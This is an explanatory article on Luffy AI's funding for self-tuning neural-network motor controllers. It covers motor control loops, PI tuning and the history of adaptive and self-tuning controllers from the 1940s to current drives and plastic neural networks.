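# Luffy AI's £8.1 million funding round and self-tuning AI for electric motors

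## How an electric motor is controlled and why it has to be tuned

In July 2026 Luffy AI, a company founded by two former fusion physicists at Culham in Oxfordshire, raised £8.1 million in a round led by the investor BGF. It raised the money to put small neural networks inside the electronics that run industrial motors. Young (2026), in *Luffy AI banks £8.1m as former fusion scientists take on a century*, reported the company's claim that these networks keep adjusting themselves to the motor and its load while the motor runs, without retraining from the cloud.

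Tuning a motor controller means choosing its settings to suit a particular motor and load. Some settings affect how well the motor follows commands, and others affect how much electricity it uses. Luffy AI trains neural networks in simulation and is aiming them first at pumps, fans and conveyors. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. The Next Web's *Luffy AI raises £8.1M to put self-tuning AI inside the world’s electric* reports the company's claim that a motor that tunes itself to its load will use less energy, take less time to set up and perform better. These benefits depend on which settings the networks change.

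### From mains current to torque

The most common industrial motor is the three-phase induction motor. Its fixed outer part, the stator, holds three sets of windings, and the supply feeds them alternating currents a third of a cycle apart. Together these currents produce a magnetic field that rotates inside the stator. The rotor, the part that turns, carries a cage of metal bars with no electrical connection to the outside. As the field moves past the bars, it induces currents in them and pushes on those currents, which turns the rotor. The turning force on the shaft is called torque.

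The rotor always turns a little slower than the field, a difference engineers call slip. If it caught up, the field would no longer sweep past the bars, and the induced currents and the torque would die away. In *Mastering the VFD Digital Twin* (2026), a University of Porto laboratory exercise, students configure the electronics for a quarter-horsepower motor rated at 1,725 revolutions per minute. The field of a four-pole motor of that kind turns at 1,800 on a 60 Hz supply, so the slip at full load is about 4%. A heavier load slows the rotor and increases the slip, and the larger induced currents produce more torque until it balances the load again.

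A permanent-magnet motor has magnets in the rotor instead of a cage. Its rotor locks on to the rotating field and turns at exactly the same speed. The magnets supply the rotor's magnetic field, or flux, without using electricity, whereas an induction motor has to draw current to maintain its flux for as long as it runs, even when the shaft carries almost no load.

An induction motor connected straight to the mains runs at essentially one speed, because the mains frequency fixes how fast its magnetic field rotates. A variable-frequency drive (a "drive" for short), connected between the mains and the motor, allows the speed to vary. A rectifier in the drive turns the alternating current into direct current, and a capacitor smooths it. Electronic switches then chop the direct voltage into pulses. *Control Loop*, a Schneider Electric product help page, describes drives that do this at 4,000,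 8,000 or 16,000 cycles a second. By varying the width of the pulses, the drive makes the average voltage rise and fall in a wave, at whatever frequency and height the software sets.

Voltage and frequency have to change together. The flux is roughly proportional to voltage divided by frequency, so a motor built for 400 volts at 50 Hz needs about 200 volts at 25 Hz to keep the same flux. The simplest drives store this relation as a fixed curve. Danfoss, a Danish drive maker, says in *Which frequency inverter fits your motor?* that almost any motor will run on such a curve, but that only software adapted to the type of motor can optimise every operating point as the load changes. So drives that adjust to the load in this way are already on sale.

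### Loops within loops

A control loop is a repeated cycle: measure a quantity, compare it with its target, correct the difference. A drive that keeps up the water pressure in a building runs three of them, each setting the target for the next:

```
pressure target → [pressure loop] → speed target → [speed loop]
   → torque target → [current loop] → voltage → motor and pump
```

When someone opens a tap, the pressure falls and the pressure loop raises the target speed. The motor is now running below that target, so the speed loop raises the target torque. The current loop then raises the voltage until the windings carry the current needed to produce that torque.

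The innermost loop, which controls current, is the fastest because current in a winding can change within about a millisecond. In *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Petrovic, Susto and Cenedese (2026) sampled the current of an industrial drive every 50 microseconds and could judge how well the loop worked from a 40-millisecond test pulse. On Schneider Electric's drives, the current loop repeats every 62.5 or 125 microseconds.

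Speed changes more slowly, since the torque has to accelerate a mass. Schneider Electric's speed loop also repeats every 125 microseconds, but this is separate from how long the speed takes to settle. In *Design of PI speed controller of motor drive with hardware and software*, Brasili, Ippoliti and colleagues (2026) ran a speed loop every 2 milliseconds on a small motor that moved a carriage along a screw. The speed settled 24 to 90 milliseconds after each of the first three changes in target speed. A large fan's speed can take many seconds to settle.

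The process loop, which controls pressure or flow, is slower still. A participant in the online forum discussion *Cascade Loop Specifications* puts a flow loop's response time at a few seconds, with a correction at least once a second.

Each outer loop is deliberately slower than the one inside it. If it were as fast, it would correct a second time before its first correction had taken effect, and the two loops could drive each other into oscillation. In *motor control loop sampling time*, a thread on the support forum of the chip maker Texas Instruments, an engineer gives the rule of thumb that each outer loop should be five to ten times slower than the one inside it. Texas Instruments' *Current Loops in Servo Drives* emphasizes the innermost loop because its speed limits every loop around it.

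### Field-oriented control

The current loop has an awkward job. The three winding currents are waves that never stop changing, and each of them contributes both to the flux and to the torque. Field-oriented control, the standard method in better drives, is a change of viewpoint that removes both difficulties. The software describes the currents as someone riding on the rotor's magnetic field would see them:

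```
three winding currents + angle of the rotor flux
   → flux current (along the field)       → own controller ─┐
   → torque current (at right angles)     → own controller ─┤
   three winding voltages  ← converted back to the stator  ←┘
```

When the motor runs steadily, the two components stay constant relative to the turning field. A simple controller can hold a constant value far more easily than it can follow a wave. The components also have separate effects, so Petrovic and colleagues could send pulses through the flux component in their tests while holding the torque component at zero, which kept the motor from producing torque.

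How the current components combine to produce torque depends on the type of motor. In guidance for its motor-control chips, Texas Instruments (2013) gives the torque of a permanent-magnet motor as proportional to the magnets' flux times the torque current. For an induction motor, torque is proportional to the field current times the torque current. An induction motor's drive can therefore, within limits, produce the same torque with a strong field and a small torque current or with a weaker field and a larger torque current.

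### The PI law, and what a change of load does to it

In most drives the controller in each loop is a PI controller, short for proportional-integral. Its output u depends on the error e, the target minus the measurement:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt

The first term reacts to the present error. On its own, it would leave the speed permanently slightly off target, because a steady load needs a steady torque and this term produces torque only while there is an error. The second term adds up the error over time and keeps growing until the error is gone. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, prove that if a loop with this second term settles, its error is zero.

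The constants Kp and Ki, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacts. A real drive stores them as numbers in memory. Petrovic and colleagues searched whole numbers from 500 to 10,000 for each gain.

Whether a pair of gains is good depends on the machine. Take a speed loop and assume, as Texas Instruments does in its own derivation, a stiff shaft and no friction, and treat the current loop as instantaneous. The torque then accelerates the combined inertia J of motor and load, where inertia is the resistance of a rotating mass to a change of speed. A disturbance to the speed changes over time as e^(st), where s solves

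J s² + Kp s + Ki = 0

Åström and Murray derive the general form of this equation. The disturbance fades smoothly if the equation has two real, negative solutions, and oscillates as it fades if the solutions are complex. There is no oscillation when the damping ratio, ζ = Kp / (2√(Ki·J)), is 1 or above. The further the ratio is below 1, the longer the oscillation lasts.

Suppose Kp is 0.5, Ki is 6.25, and the motor and its load have a combined inertia of 0.01 kg m². The damping ratio is 0.5 / (2 × 0.25) = 1. Both solutions are −25, so a disturbance fades with a time constant of 0.04 seconds. A sudden load torque of 1 newton metre makes the speed dip by about 1.5 radians per second (14 revolutions per minute) and then return to its target without overshooting.

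If the same motor drives a load that raises J to 0.05 and the gains stay the same, the damping ratio falls to about 0.45 and the solutions become −5 ± 10i. The same load torque causes a smaller dip in speed, about 1 radian per second, because the heavier machine is harder to slow down. But the speed then overshoots its target by a fifth of the dip and swings about it with a period of 0.63 seconds. The difference is plainer when the target changes. In a common variant of the control law, the proportional term acts only on the measured speed. The light machine then reaches a new target speed with no overshoot, while the heavy one overshoots by 21% of the change.

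An engineer who knows the new inertia can correct for it by multiplying both gains by five, which returns both solutions to −25. Otherwise, the engineer has to adjust the gains by trial and error. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, raising Kp alone adds damping, while raising Ki alone speeds up a sluggish loop but eventually makes it oscillate. Kp cannot be raised indefinitely because real loops have delays, noisy sensors and a maximum current. Brasili and colleagues chose their gains conservatively because of a one-millisecond delay.

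They also accepted a design that, in theory, would overshoot by about 20%, nearly the same as the heavy machine in the example, and relied on friction to reduce the overshoot. That counted as good tuning for their carriage, but the same overshoot might tear the product on a machine that winds thin film. Whether a controller is well tuned depends on the job, so someone has to define the goal before a controller can tune itself.

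### Two meanings of tuning a motor to its load

Changing the gains alters how the motor moves from one state to another, including how fast it responds, whether it overshoots, and how far its speed dips when a load comes on. It has very little effect on how much electricity a steadily running motor uses, because the motor draws the same power under any gains that hold the same speed and flux. Gains affect energy use mainly when a machine starts and stops all day or when a badly tuned loop never settles.

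A motor's energy use depends on its operating point, which is the speed and flux at which it runs. Slowing a pump to the speed the building needs saves the energy otherwise spent pushing water through a half-closed valve. Lowering the flux can reduce the current in the motor. Suppose a lightly loaded induction motor carries 4 amperes of flux current and 1 ampere of torque current. Torque is proportional to the product of the two, so 2 amperes of each gives the same torque. The heat in the stator windings is proportional to the sum of their squares, so it falls from 17 units to 8. The rotor bars run hotter, which offsets part of that saving. A weaker field also leaves less torque in reserve, so the speed dips further if the load suddenly returns before the flux has built up again.

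Public descriptions of Luffy AI's product do not separate controller tuning from energy saving. In April 2026, Matthew Carr, the company's co-founder and chief executive, described to IoT Insider a motor, pump or ventilation system that learns its own characteristics after installation and tunes itself for efficiency and performance. Finding the gains automatically would make set-up faster, but lowering energy bills would also require the network to choose the flux or the speed. A test of one benefit is therefore not evidence for the other.

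The distinction also affects which customers could benefit most. A pump or fan has nearly the same inertia throughout its life, so controller gains that suit it on the first day mostly remain suitable, and the possible savings come from adjusting its operating point. A conveyor's inertia can change within a day, since it may run empty in the morning and loaded at noon, much like the two machines in the example.

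### Commissioning by hand, and what undoes it

Commissioning means setting up and testing a machine after it is installed and before it enters service. Danfoss sells this as a service called DrivePro Start-up, in which its engineers inspect the installation, set the drive's parameters and test the motor's performance against a checklist. The engineers, whether Danfoss's or the customer's, start with the rated voltage, current, frequency and speed on the motor's nameplate. They then set limits on speed and current and choose how quickly the motor may accelerate.

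The next step is to set the gains, which is usually easier for the current loop than for the speed loop. The current loop depends on the motor's electrical properties, and Schneider Electric's drives adapt it automatically from nameplate data. The speed loop depends on the load attached to the shaft. The user must enter the load's inertia and any gear ratio correctly before a Schneider Electric drive can work out a suitable gain. The company says most machines will then run on the default settings, but that close tracking usually requires optimising them. If a belt or coupling vibrates, the engineer also sets filters to suppress the resonance.

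The inertia is often unknown, and measuring it properly takes work even on a laboratory bench. Brasili and colleagues first ran the motor at a series of steady speeds in both directions and calculated the friction from the current. Friction was over a third higher in one direction than in the other. They then spun the motor up, switched off the power and fitted the inertia to its deceleration curve. The result was 9.5 millionths of a kg m², about 1.5 times the rotor's own inertia. They calculated the gains only after taking these measurements.

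On a factory floor, engineers mostly tune without a model. They change the target speed, look at the response, adjust a gain and try again. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (Pachner, Otta and colleagues, 2026) reports that most industrial loops of this family are still tuned this way, and Petrovic and colleagues describe the same trial and error on drives. Such statements usually come with a figure from a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. It found that 97% used the PI law or its close relative PID, which adds a term for the error's rate of change. But the survey counted types of controller and did not measure how people tune them. The evidence that hand tuning still prevails on drives comes from the testimony of people who work on the problem, many of whom are proposing a replacement.

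Zukerman (2026), in *How AI is Promising an Electric Motor Calibration Breakthrough*, says an expert takes hours to tune each motor. Zukerman works for the chip maker Analog Devices, which is developing its own AI tuning method. The article also attributes wasted energy and early wear to poor tuning, but it reports results for tracking error, which the gains and related corrections affect. It includes no energy measurements.

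Even careful settings can go out of date. Zukerman lists a new load, a new speed profile and a drift in temperature as reasons to repeat the whole procedure. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so warming a winding by 60 degrees raises its resistance by nearly a quarter. In an induction motor, the resistance of the rotor bars rises too, and many drives use that resistance to calculate the direction of the flux. When the value is wrong, the software no longer separates flux current from torque current cleanly. As the machinery wears, bearings gain friction, belts slacken and screws begin to stick. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, treat retuning during operation as routine in process plants, which may have thousands of loops.

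Few owners send an engineer back every time a load changes. Instead, they usually use a single cautious setting that works acceptably across the whole range. For the two machines above, cutting Ki from 6.25 to 1.25 and leaving Kp at 0.5 gives the heavy machine a damping ratio of 1, so it no longer overshoots after a disturbance. The light machine does not oscillate either, but the time constant of the slowest part of its recovery rises from 0.04 to 0.38 seconds. A machine that switches between these loads would therefore respond more than nine times as slowly as it could when running light, in order to avoid overshooting when running heavy.

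## Motor controllers that tune themselves, from the 1940s to today's drives

In July 2026, Kate Ronayne, an investor at BGF, said Luffy AI was "disrupting an industry norm that has stood for 100 years". According to The Next Web, she was referring to embedding AI directly in physical machines and relying less on specialist engineers to commission them. The norm, then, is that a trained person sets up each controller. Engineers have been trying for decades to make that unnecessary. Some of their controllers tune themselves once, on command. Others, which have a more troubled history, keep changing their settings while the machine runs, as Luffy AI says its networks do.

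### A recipe for hand tuning, 1942

J.G. Ziegler and N.B. Nichols worked for the Taylor Instrument Companies in Rochester, New York, which made air-operated controllers for industrial plants. According to Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID controller*, Taylor carried out extensive investigations to find a way of choosing a controller's settings. The outcome was a recipe that Ziegler and Nichols (1942), in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*, offered to engineers who had no time for the mathematics. For a PI controller it runs as follows:

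1. Switch off the integral term, so that only the proportional gain acts.
2. Raise that gain until a small disturbance starts an oscillation that neither grows nor fades. Note the gain, Ku, and the period of the oscillation, Pu.
3. Set Kp to 0.45 × Ku, and Ki to Kp × 1.2 / Pu.

Their test process began to oscillate at a gain of 10 (in pounds per square inch of air pressure per inch of pen movement), with a period of 0.8 minutes. The recipe therefore gave a proportional gain of 4.5 and an integral term that repeated the proportional correction 1.5 times a minute.

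Ziegler and Nichols aimed for an oscillation in which each wave is a quarter the size of the one before. In a simple second-order loop, that corresponds to a damping ratio of about 0.22, less than half that of the heavy machine that overshot in the earlier example. That much oscillation would be too much for many motors. Ziegler and Nichols advised a lower gain where sudden valve movements would upset the rest of the plant.

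For changing loads, it recommends the cautious compromise that owners of motors still make, with settings chosen to suit the most difficult load.

### The X-15's adaptive autopilot

Aircraft have an extreme form of the changing-load problem. A tail movement that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air does almost nothing at the edge of space. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) dates the US Air Force's first studies of a self-adjusting autopilot to 1956. After trials on two jet types, the Air Force ordered one for the X-15, a rocket plane that flew above 350,000 feet. The system made 65 flights, the first in December 1961.

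The autopilot compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with that of a simple model, which covered 63% of the way to a new pitch command in half a second. It multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the tail accordingly. A high gain made the aircraft follow the model closely, but too high a gain made it oscillate. The autopilot therefore raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, and then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule:

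```
signal = |control output, filtered to the frequencies of oscillation| − threshold
signal above zero → lower the gain
signal below zero → raise the gain
```

The autopilot searched for the edge of instability, as Ziegler and Nichols had an engineer do, but it stayed near that edge instead of then halving the gain.

NASA found that the system responded almost uniformly across very different flight conditions, and that its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data for the aircraft. It did best during re-entry, when conditions changed most, and damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two kinds of system about equally.

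The signal was unreliable. Electrical noise or a sharp command from the pilot could look like an oscillation, and the gain then dropped when nothing was unstable. Slack in the mechanical linkage hid small movements, so no oscillation appeared and the gain drifted too high. When a larger disturbance took up the slack, the pilot's controls shook.

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 with this autopilot broke apart, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to Dydek and colleagues, an electrical disturbance degraded control during the climb, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet, but the autopilot then began to oscillate, and the aircraft stayed in its dive until the forces on it exceeded its strength.

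According to NASA's 1971 report, that oscillation could sustain itself because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move only so fast. Large commands saturated the system and masked the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose above its critical value. A motor drive has a comparable limit in the current it can supply, and an adaptive controller that doesn't account for this limit will tune itself incorrectly when the motor cannot respond.

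NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment and treats the control system as a contributor. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) found that electrical and instrument failures also affected the pilot's decisions. Dydek and colleagues reproduced most of the events in simulation, but only by assuming that one tail surface had lost 80% of its effectiveness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

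### The self-tuning regulator, 1973

Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark, at Lund in Sweden, took a different route. Their controller has no need to hunt for the edge of instability, because it builds a small mathematical model of the machine from ordinary measurements and calculates its settings from the model. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, illustrates the method with a process in which y is the deviation from target, u is the controller's output and a is an unknown constant:

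y(t+1) = −a · y(t) + u(t) + random disturbance

At every sample the regulator carries out two steps.

1. **Estimate.** It finds the value of a that best fits all the measurements so far, in the sense of least squares:

   a_est = − Σ y(k) · [y(k+1) − u(k)] / Σ y(k)²

2. **Control.** It sets u(t) = a_est · y(t). If the estimate is right, this cancels the predicted deviation, and only the random part is left.

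Then it takes the next measurement and repeats both steps. In a motor's speed loop, the most useful unknown to estimate would be how much a given torque changes the speed between samples. With samples 2 milliseconds apart, 1 newton metre changes the speed by 0.2 radians per second in the light machine from the earlier example and by 0.04 in the heavy one. A regulator that estimates this number can adjust to the new inertia without anyone measuring it.

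When successive disturbances are related to each other, the least-squares estimate of *a* is wrong. Åström showed that the regulator can still reach the best possible gain, because the error in the estimate is exactly the one needed. In his simulation, the gain came very close to this value within 50 samples. However, the two main theorems in Åström and Wittenmark's *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (1973) assume that the estimates settle down.

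Engineers soon used the method outside the laboratory. By 1975 Åström could list a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker whose adaptive autopilot had been running for more than a year. The simplest version took no more than 30 lines of code. An engineer still had to choose the form of the model, the starting estimates, the sampling rate and how quickly the regulator should discount old data. Åström judged these choices easier than tuning a complex controller directly, and reported that engineers learned the method after short training. The most common mistake was to apply it to a control design that would have failed even with a perfect model.

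### The relay auto-tuner, 1984

Åström's next method, with Tore Hägglund, automated the Ziegler–Nichols recipe. Raising the gain by hand until a plant oscillates is slow, and an overshoot past the critical gain can be dangerous. Åström and Hägglund (1984), in *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins*, replaced that search with a simple switch, or relay. Hang, Astrom and Wang (2002), in *Relay feedback auto-tuning of process controllers*, describe the procedure:

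1. An operator presses a button, and the relay takes over from the PI controller.
2. The relay pushes with a fixed strength, +d, whenever the measurement is below target and −d whenever it is above.
3. Because the process responds late, it overshoots each time, and the loop settles into a steady oscillation. The tuner measures its amplitude, A, and its period, Pu.
4. The tuner calculates the critical gain, Ku = 4d / (πA).
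5. It works out Kp and Ki from a table such as the Ziegler–Nichols one, and the PI controller takes over again.

The 4/π in step 4 comes from the relay's square-wave output. A square wave of height d contains a sine wave of height 4d/π at the same frequency, plus faster ripples that most machines smooth out. The machine turns that sine wave into one of height A, so the gain that would exactly make up for the change and keep the oscillation going is 4d/π divided by A.

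Suppose the relay applies a torque of plus or minus 1 newton metre, and the speed swings 2 radians per second above and below its target, completing a cycle every 0.1 seconds. Then Ku is 0.64, and the recipe gives a Kp of 0.29 and a Ki of 3.4.

The operator can keep the oscillation small by choosing a small d, so the process stays close to its target. Unlike the self-tuning regulator, the tuner needs no advance estimate of how fast the process is. It loses some accuracy because it measures the machine at a single frequency and treats a square wave as a sine wave. Hang and colleagues report a simulation in which the ordinary relay gave an estimate of 1.66 for a time constant of 2, even though the gain and delay of the process were given. A relay with unequal pushes in the two directions gave 1.999.

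Auto-tuners have been on the market since 1981, and the relay version had been in industrial use for more than 15 years when Hang and colleagues wrote. For about forty years, then, plant operators have been able to tune a controller by pressing a button, without a specialist present. These controllers tune themselves only when someone starts the process, and their gains otherwise stay fixed.

### Why continuous adaptation earned distrust

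By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several controllers with continuously changing gains were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's basic structure, including how many stages of delay separated its input from its output. That assumption always fails to some degree, because shafts twist, sensors lag and amplifiers take time to respond. Control engineers call such effects unmodelled dynamics when the designer's model leaves them out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that these effects could make such controllers unstable.

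Their example was a process that behaves almost like a simple first-order lag with a gain of 2. It also contains a faster, well-damped component that the controller's design leaves out. The controller has two adjustable gains, one on the target r and one on the measurement y:

u = k · r − g · y

For the simple lag alone, any positive g is stable. The fast component changes that. With it, disturbances evolve according to the solutions of

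s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458g = 0

and the loop becomes unstable once g exceeds about 17. Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations with g at 0.65, some 26 times below the limit, where the loop was comfortably stable. A controller with its gains fixed there would have stayed stable indefinitely.

With a constant target and a modest sine-wave disturbance, the adaptive controller became unstable. This happened fairly quickly when the disturbance was at the frequency where the real process lagged half a cycle. At half that frequency, the output seemed to settle into a small steady ripple, but g rose slowly for several hundred seconds and then the loop broke down.

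The creep comes from the adaptation rule, which changes g at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by the measurement. A PI controller's integral term adds up only the error, so a ripple that swings equally above and below zero cancels out over each cycle. But when the same ripple is present in both the error and the measurement, their product has a nonzero average, which accumulates. This is plainest in the run where Rohrs and colleagues set the target to zero and added a constant disturbance. The error and the measurement are then the same number, so their product is a square and g can only go up.

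This slow movement is called parameter drift. Reducing the disturbance delays the failure but does not prevent it. Halving the part that reaches the output makes the drift take four times as long. A machine with this fault may pass every acceptance test and fail months later.

In a commentary printed with the paper, Åström traced the trouble to the signals. When the process stays at a constant target, y equals r, and only the difference between the two gains matters. Here k − g has to be 0.5. The starting gains, k = 1.14 and g = 0.65, satisfy this almost exactly, but so do k = 17.5 and g = 17, which put the loop on the edge of instability. Steady measurements can't distinguish the two pairs, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line from one to the other. The controller needs persistent excitation, meaning signals that vary enough to determine every quantity it is estimating.

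Motors often run too steadily to provide all the information a self-tuning controller needs. A ventilation fan that turns at one speed for weeks provides some information about its friction and air resistance but none about its inertia, which matters only when the speed changes.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the published algorithms with confidence on real machines. They reported the same results for the sampled-data algorithms, including the self-tuning regulator. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the successes on the supertanker and the paper machine, and they acknowledged the conflict by calling for research into how working adaptive systems differed from the theory. Part of the difference was that practical systems contained safeguards that the theory left out.

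A **dead zone** stops the controller from adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. In *A Hammerstein-Weiner Modification of Adaptive Autopilot for Parameter Drift Mitigation*, Chee, Oveissi and colleagues tested this on a small four-rotor drone. Without a dead zone, the adaptive gains drifted, and the drone's pitch began to oscillate rapidly about 20 seconds into the flight. Three versions of the dead zone suppressed the oscillation, and the drone followed its path about as well as before. The simplest version, an on-off threshold, worked best. The drawback is that the controller doesn't adapt to small errors even when they are real.

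**Limits on parameters.** The designer confines each gain to a range known to be safe. In the Rohrs example, capping g at 10 would have kept the feedback gain below the point of instability. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, derived a stability guarantee for controllers limited in this way, which applies to linear machines whose internal states can all be measured. However, the safe range has to be known beforehand, and a narrow range leaves the controller little room to adapt.

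With **deliberate excitation**, the controller adds a small test signal to keep the measurements informative. Rohrs and colleagues warned that the signal must be strong enough to dominate the disturbances and slow enough to avoid exciting the unmodelled dynamics. On a motor, this means making the speed or current wobble. Åström's alternative was to monitor the excitation and switch off the adaptation when the excitation is too weak, following what he called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

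The Rohrs result means that a good response in the first hour is weak evidence of a good response in the thousandth hour, particularly for a pump that runs steadily. It does not prove that Luffy AI's networks will drift, because a continuously adapting neural network does not necessarily follow the equations behind that result.

### What drives on sale already do

The self-tuning functions in today's drives reflect this history. Most either tune once, during a test that supplies its own excitation, or keep adjusting one or two physical quantities whose plausible range the manufacturer knows.

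The most widespread self-tuning method is the motor identification run. The engineer enters the data from the motor's nameplate, and the drive applies test voltages to the motor and calculates the resistance and inductance of its windings from the resulting currents. ABB, Danfoss and Siemens all offer a version that keeps the shaft still. ABB and Siemens also offer runs that turn the motor, which measure its magnetic behaviour more accurately but may require the engineer to uncouple the load. The run happens at commissioning, and its results fit the motor at the temperature it had then.

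Some drives, including models in Siemens's Sinamics range, use a measured or calculated temperature to keep correcting the rotor resistance as the motor warms up. Estimating the resistance from the currents alone is difficult. If the rotor resistance of the 1,725-revolution motor described earlier rises by a quarter, the slip needed for the same torque grows from 75 to 94 revolutions per minute, and the true speed falls to 1,706. The steady current is the same in both cases, so a drive with no speed sensor cannot use it to distinguish a cooler rotor turning at 1,725 from a warmer one turning at 1,706. With no load, hardly any current flows in the rotor, so the currents provide little information about its resistance.

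Servo drives, which position the moving parts of machines such as robots and packaging lines, go further. Mitsubishi's real-time auto-tuning estimates the load's inertia from the current and the changes in speed, and recalculates the gains to match. If the same torque produces only a fifth of the acceleration, the inertia has risen fivefold, and the drive makes the correction that the engineer in the earlier example had to make by hand. The estimate depends on brisk acceleration and braking, and sudden outside forces or loose couplings can make it inaccurate. When the estimate is unreliable, the engineer can enter a fixed value for the inertia instead.

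Yaskawa's Sigma-7 servo drives come with a "tuning-less" function switched on. It is meant to give a stable response with widely different loads, without the engineer setting any gains first. An engineer who wants a faster or more precise response runs a separate tuning procedure. Siemens's one-button tuning moves the machine back and forth within a distance the engineer allows, measures its inertia and resonances, and then sets the gains and filters.

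Energy optimisers from ABB and Danfoss lower the motor's flux when the load is light and restore it when the load returns. They do this for as long as the motor runs, without changing the controller's gains.

| Function | When it acts | What it adjusts | What the engineer still provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor identification run (ABB, Danfoss, Siemens) | Once, at commissioning | Electrical model of the motor | Nameplate data, limits on speed and current |
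| Resistance correction (Siemens) | Continuously | Winding resistances used to calculate flux | Temperature sensor or thermal data |
| One-button tuning (Siemens) | Once, on command | Gains and resonance filters | Permitted travel, desired briskness |
| Real-time auto-tuning (Mitsubishi) | Continuously, learning when the speed changes | Inertia estimate and gains | Desired speed of response |
| Tuning-less mode (Yaskawa) | Continuously | Response to different loads | Little at first; a response level if the machine vibrates |
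| Energy optimiser (ABB, Danfoss) | Continuously | Flux | Whether to use it; in some drives, a minimum flux |

These are descriptions of what the functions are designed to do. How well each works on a particular machine is a matter for tests.

### What is left to improve

Ronayne's claim of a hundred years is partly right. The industrial manufacturer Parker writes in a guide to servo tuning that trial and error was for decades the most common way to choose gains, and people who work on drives still describe it as the usual practice. But a hundred years is too long, because even in 1942 only a few controllers had a continuously adjustable integral term. Commercial alternatives to trial and error have also existed since the early 1980s. Motor controllers that tune themselves on the machine's own hardware, without a specialist, were established products before Luffy AI existed.

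A new method has the clearest opportunity in ordinary drives with changing loads. Continuous inertia estimation is mainly a feature of servo drives, while a general-purpose drive on a conveyor usually keeps the speed-loop gains set at commissioning. A small neural network that brought the same ability to cheaper hardware would be useful even if the ability were not new.

Tuning is harder to improve on machines that a single inertia figure describes badly, such as those with slack gears, sticking screws or stretching belts. Existing estimators work poorly on these machines, and a network trained on simulations of such faults might do better. But unmodelled dynamics are also strongest in these machines, so any gain in performance would have to come with evidence that the controller stays stable over long periods.

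Better speed-loop gains would bring little benefit in pumps and fans, and energy optimisers already adjust the flux. To improve on them, a new method would have to find operating points with lower losses or recover faster when load suddenly returns to a weakly magnetised motor. It could also save time at commissioning, although someone must still set the machine's safe speed limit and define good performance. A convincing trial would compare the neural network with a modern drive that has its self-tuning and energy-saving functions switched on, because earlier methods have already beaten poorly tuned PI controllers.

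## Neural networks that keep changing after training, 2000 to 2026

Luffy AI's public descriptions of its method do not include an algorithm. According to The Next Web, the company trains sparse neural networks (networks with relatively few connections) in simulation, then refines them on the real machine using live feedback. An unofficial copy of Luffy AI's technology page describes the networks as "evolved", and a copy of its home page, *AI automation is needed to make industry viable in the West*, places the learning system inside the network. Luffy AI's *Revolutionising Industrial Control with Adaptive Intelligence* gives the subject of co-founder Alex Meakins's PhD as neuroevolution in one place and as fusion and plasma physics in another. Neuroevolution trains neural networks by randomly varying many candidates and keeping the best in each generation.

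The published research closest to these descriptions is on plastic networks, whose connection strengths keep changing during use, following rules fixed in training. Luffy AI's own algorithm may differ.

### Frozen weights and moving weights

Each unit in a neural network multiplies every incoming signal by a number, the weight of that connection. It then adds the results and passes the sum through a curve that keeps the output within limits, often −1 and 1. In an ordinary network, training sets the weights and they stay fixed afterwards. If such a network receives only the present speed error, it reacts to an error of 10 revolutions per minute in the same way whether a conveyor is empty or full.

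In a plastic network, each weight keeps changing by a rule such as

Δw = η · (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

Here x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit, and η sets the speed of change. The term A·x·y follows the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active together, so researchers call such rules Hebbian.

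If η = 0.1, A = 1, B = C = 0 and D = −0.1, then activities of x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 change the weight by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.03, so a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.43. If the activities are 0.2 and 0.3, the weight falls by 0.004. With these coefficients, the weight rises when the product of the two activities is above 0.1 and falls when it is below.

The rule contains no target or score, but it can still make the weight depend on a property of the machine. In the earlier example, a torque of 1 newton metre applied for 2 milliseconds changed the light machine's speed by 0.2 radians per second and the heavy machine's by 0.04. If x is the torque and y is the resulting change in speed, the weight rises by 0.01 at each update on the light machine and falls by 0.006 on the heavy one. After a short acceleration, the weight differs between the two machines, and the rest of the network can use that difference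 to react more strongly on the heavy one.

That only works with suitable coefficients, and a network with hundreds of connections needs hundreds of them. Researchers leave the choice to neuroevolution.

### An outer loop and an inner loop

For a motor controller, the search could run like this:

1. Create a set of simulated motors that differ in inertia, friction, winding temperature and sensor delay.
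2. Make several hundred copies of the current coefficients, each with small random changes.
3. Let each copy control every simulated motor. At each time step the network reads its sensors, sets its output and updates its weights by its own rules.
4. Score each copy, for example on speed error and energy use, over all the motors together.
5. Move the coefficients towards those of the copies that scored well, throw away the weights, and go back to step 2.

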